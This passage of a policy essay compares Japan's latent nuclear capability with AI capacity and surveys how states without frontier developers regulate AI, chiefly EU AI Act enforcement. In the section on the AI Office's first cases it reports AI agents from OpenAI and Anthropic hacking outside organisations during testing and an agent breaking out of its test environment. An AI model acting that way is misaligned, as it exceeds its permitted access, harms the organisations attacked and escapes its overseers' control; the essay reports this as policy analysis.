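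Sanae Takaichi wrote in a 2024 book that the ban was unrealistic if Japan expected American nuclear protection. As prime minister, in November 2025, she declined to say whether the principles would remain in Japan's security strategy. The next month an unnamed adviser reportedly told journalists that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. Takaichi then reaffirmed the principles. In June 2026 her coalition partner called for a "realistic review" of the third principle. China's state news agency, Xinhua, citing the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun, reported that her own office had encouraged the party to go further (*Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review*, 2026).

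On 14 October Takaichi told parliament that Japan still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in the strategy, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). The government plans to finish the revision by the end of the year. Voters are less attached to the principles than they used to be, or at least more willing to consider a review. Kuramitsu cites an August 2025 Asahi Shimbun poll in which 69 per cent supported keeping them, and a Nikkei poll that December in which 46 per cent did and 39 per cent wanted a review.

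*Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column for Xinhua, calls a change to the third principle the easiest first step towards Japan's own "nuclear ambitions". Chinese state media have their own reasons to say so, but the accusation is easier to make against a country with nearly ten tonnes of plutonium at home. If a country with no nuclear industry made the same proposal, it could only be about American submarines. Japan illustrates the problem Volpe describes, because its capability makes its reassurances less convincing whether or not it means to threaten anyone.

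Japan hasn't obviously gained much from the debate in Washington. Montgomery and Yoshihara report that American officials have pressed it to spend as much as 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence, and that Washington was slow to support Takaichi when China retaliated for her remarks about defending Taiwan. Kuramitsu worries that revising its non-nuclear principles could also weaken Japan as a bridge between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Japan has that role because of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and six decades of restraint, and its plutonium contributes little to it.

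### How quickly the option to build AI decays

Latent capability in AI would consist of enough chips and electricity to train a frontier model, people who know how to do it, and probably a recent model to start from. Unlike plutonium, most of this loses value quickly if nobody uses it.

The plutonium that Japan keeps in Britain shrank from 21,713 kilograms to 21,693 during 2025, a loss of less than a tenth of 1 per cent. Nobody moved any of it that year, so the loss was due to natural decay. On Raschka's count, the best open-weight model trails the leaders by only about three months, so a developer that stopped building frontier models would keep its edge for roughly that long. The plutonium would lose about one part in four thousand over the same period.

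The comparison with AI needs some care because the frontier of AI keeps moving, while the capability needed for a nuclear weapon is fixed. A bomb as crude as those of 1945 would still destroy a city. A trained model can likewise do in ten years whatever it does today, but newer models will have surpassed it, so a company that wants to return to the frontier has to catch up with them.

A company that restarts g months behind the leaders and progresses r times as fast as they do closes the gap by r − 1 months every month, so it catches up in g/(r − 1) months. After a year's pause, it would need another year at twice the leaders' speed or two years at one and a half times their speed, and it would never catch up if it only matched their speed.

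Open-weight models limit how far a company falls behind when it stops building. After a year's pause, it could start from a downloaded model about three months behind the leaders and, at twice their speed, catch up in three months. Chinese developers have also shown that a company can do well with restricted access to the best chips. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *China's AI Talent Strategy Today* (2026) describes the shock when DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025 despite American export controls, though DeepSeek had never stopped building. And if anyone with chips and good engineers can start from the same free model, being able to do so gives an abstainer no special leverage. The lag could also widen again, since *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites an older estimate of five to twelve months.

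The other ingredients last for different lengths of time. A power connection and a data centre can remain useful for decades, so they are the closest thing in AI to Japan's nuclear plants. Chips work for years, but if the leaders doubled their computing power annually, the computing power of a company that bought no new chips would fall by three quarters relative to theirs in two years. Staff may leave soonest, since rivals are eager to hire them and few people join a laboratory to keep a capability in reserve.

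Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that bomb designers depend partly on judgement that they learn by practice and can't write down, and that it could fade if they stopped. Japan has never had experienced bomb designers, which is one reason to doubt the shortest estimates of how soon it could build a bomb. An AI company that stopped training frontier models would start with many people experienced in that work and then lose them.

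### A company one step behind

A company can avoid most of this decay by continuing to train models while deliberately staying behind the leaders. It wouldn't be latent in Japan's sense, because it would still be building, but it could keep its engineers in practice and its chips in use. Paying for them would be difficult, because a company three months behind the frontier would be selling something close to what its customers could download for free. Japan's nuclear industry doesn't have this problem, because the electricity it sells doesn't lose value when another country builds a better reactor. Google could afford this from its other businesses, but a company that depends on selling access to its models would find it much harder.

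A company's threat to start building frontier AI would also frighten fewer people than a Japanese threat to build nuclear weapons. Latent nuclear capability is useful in bargaining because powerful governments badly want fewer nuclear states. The US government has shown no comparable wish for fewer American AI developers, and the accord it signed with them in September encouraged them to press ahead. Rival companies would dislike another competitor at the frontier, but they might not improve their safeguards to prevent one. If the company had held back because it thought racing was dangerous, it would also be threatening to do what it had warned against.

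An offer to stay behind if others slow down makes more sense, but it is also hard to make believable. If the company buys chips to keep its option to compete, it looks like it is preparing to race. If it sells them, its promise becomes convincing, but its rivals have less reason to slow down in return. It could follow Japan's example by letting outsiders count its chips and inspect its training runs, though that still might not prove that it was staying behind deliberately.

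Restraint of this kind may also be hard to sustain. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic once meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and the company now often leads. Japan has stopped short of building a bomb for half a century, under a treaty and inspections, with a powerful ally and most of its own voters opposed to one. Anthropic's customers, its investors and its own belief that it was the safest company to lead all gave it reasons to go faster. A company that wanted to remain in second place would need some outside restraint, such as a contract with a government that included penalties for moving ahead.

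## States without a frontier AI developer

A government could provide that kind of outside restraint, but the leading developers are in the United States and China. Other governments can't license or tax these developers as domestic companies. They can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, withhold something developers need, or try to persuade the US and Chinese governments to act.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

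Schwab and colleagues looked at what governments without a frontier AI developer had enacted. Their sample was the European Union and 19 other governments, including Australia, Brazil, Switzerland and Taiwan. They included Britain even though Google DeepMind has its offices in London, presumably because DeepMind's parent company is American.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to do what, whether the text was legally binding, and the consequences of ignoring it. Anthropic's Claude helped to find and translate passages, and a researcher checked every entry against the original. The researchers also recorded when a completed search found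 nothing on a subject, so if the data contain no provision on it, the law usually doesn't either.

The 101 documents contained 382 provisions, but only 85 of these, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own. France and Germany are among the ten because their binding rules come from the EU.

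Few of these rules apply to the companies that build the models. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, six are binding. Schwab and colleagues count only two of those six as applying to a model's developer, one in the EU's AI Act and the other Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Yet they state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. These statements are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to conclude that at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty.

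Most governments regulate what people do with AI. The sample contains 90 bans on particular uses and 24 on capabilities, and more than half of the bans specify no way of detecting a breach. A regulator can test for a dangerous capability before a model's release, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Eleven jurisdictions also have a body that evaluates AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

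The most demanding proposals outside the EU come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, whose bills would require developers to assess risks and have their systems evaluated. These countries have little AI industry to protect, which may make it easier to propose strict rules. None of the four bills has passed, and two Chilean experts said Chile's bill was unlikely to go further in its present form.

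The 22 per cent figure probably understates how much governments can get done. A Japanese expert explained that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its regulator's advice risks its licence. But this pressure works on companies that already answer to a local ministry or regulator, or want to sell to the government. It gives Japan little influence over how an American company trains its next model. The figure is also a tally of provisions, so a vague duty to keep records is counted the same as a power to take a model off the market.

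### What the EU can make developers do

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of such models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking among these risks. South Korea sets its threshold ten times higher and adds two further conditions, so a model can be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law without falling into South Korea's equivalent class.

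These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also order a company to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

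The EU's AI Office can fine a developer that refuses its request for information, so unlike METR, it doesn't depend on developers' consent. The EU gained this power without training a frontier model, because developers want to sell in its market.

The EU's technical expertise is weaker than its legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. After the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The answer was that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission has since appointed an Oxford computer scientist as lead scientific adviser and can consult a panel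 of 60 independent experts. It has also hired METR to help with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, according to Schwab and colleagues. Outside evaluators can provide skills a government lacks, and the government can get them access they could not demand themselves.

### The first cases

The AI Office's first cases concern the summer's hacking incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post".

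Both developers gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't escape), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

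On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. So far, the EU has made two frontier developers answer questions, but it hasn't fined either of them or ordered either to change anything.

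Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over either incident, because the AI Act exempts research and both took place during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, the EU can regulate finished products but not the stage at which an AI agent first learns to break out of its test. A company could also keep its most dangerous model for its own staff and never put it on the European market.

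### Paperwork for Europe or a safer model for everyone

The EU has about 450 million people, so most users of frontier AI live elsewhere. EU rules protect those users only if companies apply the same safeguards worldwide. In what is usually called the Brussels effect, a firm follows European rules everywhere because that is cheaper than running two systems. Many companies did so with the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. After paying to rebuild how they stored and handled personal data, they had little reason to maintain a weaker system for other markets.

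Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing views on whether EU rules for AI will become a worldwide standard. Christoph (2026) argues that developers can easily vary their compliance with AI law by market. A developer can give European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and everyone else the minimum, while still building only one model, which is the main expense. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost so much that companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide.

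Christoph accepts that rules for frontier models may eventually require changes to the model, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Which of them is right probably depends on the safeguard.

| What a rule requires | Could a company do it for Europe only? |
|---|---|
| A risk report for the regulator | Yes, easily |
| An age check or a filter on the chatbot's answers | Yes, by checking where the user is |
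| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Protecting the model's parameters from thieves | Hardly, since a copy stolen anywhere works everywhere |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, since the result is true of the model in every market |

Suppose a safeguard would cost a company €40 million a year in lost sales outside Europe, and a separate European version would cost €100 million a year to maintain. The company saves money by giving everyone the safeguard. If the separate version costs only €10 million, the company will offer the safeguard only in Europe. A filter costs little to switch on and off by country, so the company would limit it to Europe too, even though it may be one of the most useful protections.

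In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a form for Europeans who objected to the use of their data in training, and an age check for Italian users. Italy had no frontier developer but made OpenAI act within a month, although most of the changes were local and none required a different model.

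Companies can also leave or avoid a market. In 2024 Meta withheld new models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, and in 2025 it refused to sign the Code of Practice. The code may therefore become a worldwide standard for companies that were already fairly willing to accept it and have little effect on the rest. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act, but the Commission then has to work out case by case what the Act requires.

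European rules are most likely to help everyone through testing requirements. If the AI Office makes a developer test for a dangerous capability and the developer finds one, it will know about that capability wherever it releases the model. It could still release the model outside Europe, but it would have to explain that decision to its own staff and, if the result became public, to other governments.

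### Leicht's case against pressure from outside

Some people who care about AI safety think it is a mistake to use middle powers to influence the development of frontier AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published in early 2026, policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates should stop doing this because the pressure doesn't work and does harm.

He thinks regulation by states without a frontier AI developer doesn't work because the United States won't allow it. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice well designed, but expects that as soon as a rule becomes a real burden, the developer will ask the American government for help and use its own economic weight. He doubts that the transparency the code provides is much more useful than what California's SB 53 already requires. He thinks international appeals are even less effective, since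 most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI seem to him not to have noticed a call at the UN for "red lines", limits that no AI should cross.

Leicht writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." He argues that Europe's data protection rules spread because officials negotiated them quietly and companies had adapted before politicians took much interest. AI, by contrast, is now a matter of national strategy, and Washington watches closely for foreign attempts to govern American firms.

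Leicht argues that the harm falls on safety advocates themselves. In the United States, opponents accuse them of importing European regulation. In their own countries, they look indifferent to the national interest because they ask governments to use scarce bargaining power for the whole world's benefit. Leicht would rather they worked on defences against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, the risk that AI moves income from local workers to American companies, and preventing conflicts that new technology might set off. He allows that a middle power that grew strong by pursuing its own interests might one day influence frontier development.

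### What has happened since

The mapping partly supports Leicht. Schwab and colleagues conclude that most of these governments have already done what he recommends, because the great majority of their rules concern how people buy and use AI. They suggest that this focus may be a deliberate choice rather than a failed attempt to govern developers.

His prediction about the EU has so far been less accurate. He expected little serious enforcement of a law that governments had repeatedly delayed applying. The EU did postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027. But its powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, and the Commission began using them within about ten weeks. The difference from SB 53 also looks larger than he suggested, at least on paper. SB 53 lets California fine a developer, but the Commission can also inspect the model and order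 its withdrawal.

Publicity seems to have helped the Commission as well, although Leicht thought outside regulation needed obscurity to succeed. When agents hacked real organisations, the AI Office gained a reason to act that it would not otherwise have had. A company that has just admitted to such an incident cannot easily call questions about it unreasonable.

None of this refutes his main argument, which concerns what happens once European rules place a heavy burden on companies. Answering questions takes them little effort. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to change how it trains its models, or fined it a billion euros, the American government might well threaten tariffs or restrict exports, and nobody knows whether the Commission would hold firm. Kratsios's speech to the Security Council showed that the American government has not softened its attitude to foreign oversight.

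The claim that outside pressure backfires is harder to test. Concern about AI safety grew quickly in the United States during 2026, among AI company staff, chief executives and some members of Congress, while the EU was preparing to enforce its law. That doesn't fit well with the idea that European regulation discredits AI safety. But the growth had American causes, including the July letter and the hacking incidents, and concern might have grown more if AI safety had not been associated with Europe.

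### Withholding the machines

A few states without a frontier developer control essential parts of the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies produce much of the memory used with them, and Japanese firms dominate the markets for several of the chemicals and tools used to make them. If these suppliers stopped deliveries, no American developer could replace them for years.

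So far, governments have mostly used their power over the chip supply chain to support American policy. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it joined Japan in restricting older equipment too. Using this power against the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines depend on light sources from its factory in San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over many foreign products that contain American technology. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence.

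China has shown that a supplier can sometimes make Washington retreat. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend their measures for a year. China could risk this because its economy is huge and it doesn't need American protection, neither of which is true of the Netherlands.

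An embargo would also work slowly. A developer cut off from new chips would keep the chips it had and could keep finding better ways to use them. A ban on chip-making machines alone would take even longer to have an effect, because existing factories would keep making chips. An embargo might therefore delay dangerous models if they are several years away, but if they are one year away, it might do little except persuade developers to hurry while their lead lasts.

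Leicht agrees that these countries have "real leverage", but calls using it "economically suicidal". He warns that middle powers might try to halt AI in desperation if they felt threatened enough by it, which would make the period when advanced AI arrives even less stable.

### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed that middle powers act together to stop the development of superintelligence. Leicht describes their plan as a coalition prepared to threaten sabotage of critical digital infrastructure, including that of the United States, which is an ally of most of the coalition's likely members. He criticizes the proposal but respects its honesty. Many campaigners want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and he thinks this is the only public attempt to work out what it would take to impose one from outside.

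Leicht objects that the plan gives members no way out, and that each would gain a great deal by deserting. A country that deserted could expect American gratitude, along with the sales its former partners had given up. Suppose a coalition needs four essential suppliers and each has an 80 per cent chance of resisting American pressure. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four resist is only 41 per cent. The true odds are probably worse, because each desertion makes the next more attractive.

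The plan also carries risks that a trade embargo doesn't. A government threatened with sabotage might treat the threat as one of attack and strike first. It might also move its AI projects into secret military facilities that outsiders couldn't inspect. If the coalition could sabotage only the developers within its reach, others that were no more careful might take the lead.

Supporters of the proposal could reasonably answer that these risks are small beside human extinction. A government convinced that an American company was about to build something that would kill everyone would hardly care about losing an alliance. But the plan requires several governments to be convinced enough, at the same moment, to risk their security and prosperity. Governments that were half convinced could try safer measures first, such as enforcing the laws they already have, or selling chips only to buyers who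 let inspectors see how they use them.

### Who would lead a treaty

If the builders agreed to limits, nobody would have to force them. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of all but the smallest clusters of AI chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

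Under a draft treaty written by researchers, the United States and China would lead the treaty's council because the agreement can't work without them. Other countries could join and share in the inspections, but they would have no comparable leadership role. Members could also act against a country that tries to build superintelligence despite the treaty, and the United States and China would be much better able to take such action than any other country.

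In one respect, the draft treats other states better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, because the United States and China would have to stop large training runs as soon as it took effect, instead of only promising to negotiate. But its limit is a hundred times lower than California's threshold for a frontier model, so it would also restrict developers in countries such as France and Canada that have never reached the frontier. Those countries would give up the chance to catch up, while the two countries leading the agreement had already been ahead.

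Countries that make chips and chip-making equipment could gain more from this kind of treaty than from an embargo. Inspectors could hardly keep track of the world's AI chips without help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which know what their companies produce and who buys it. Washington and Beijing would value that help, so these countries could ask for a larger voice in return. But neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to such a treaty, and the researchers themselves say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

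### Paris and the United Nations

France has tried persuasion. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

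France persuaded two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to sign a document it had organised. But both had already agreed to admit outside evaluators, so the promise of testing added little for them, particularly as the words "where appropriate" let them decide when it applies. Shared alerts could be more useful to a country like Canada, because a government that receives an early warning can protect its own networks even if it can't change the model. It is not yet clear whether the companies will send warnings that embarrass them.

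On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can put a question before every government at once, which neither France nor the EU can do, and a deadline gives campaigners something to hold governments to. But he can't make the United States or China accept oversight because, as Leicht points out, the UN has no real power over a matter when a major power is unwilling.

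### Has any state refused on principle?

No government in this record is known to have had the means to build frontier AI and decided against it because it was too dangerous. Schwab and colleagues chose their sample by whether a jurisdiction had a frontier developer, not by why it lacked one, so a government that had quietly decided against building would look the same in their data as one that couldn't afford to build. Several of the richer governments, including Britain's, plainly want a frontier developer.

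Leicht's closest example of principled abstention is a view among campaigners, not a government policy. He writes that safety advocates in Europe have hesitated to support more computing capacity and European frontier models, partly because these might add another competitor to the race. He thinks this is a bad reason to oppose them, although he considers the economic objections sound. If a European government could afford to build frontier AI but refused for this reason, it would be the first good test of what a state loses by refusing. The state would keep its market and its share of the EU's legal powers. Any loss of influence is harder to predict, because it would depend on whether other governments thought its restraint made its warnings more credible or merely saved them a competitor.
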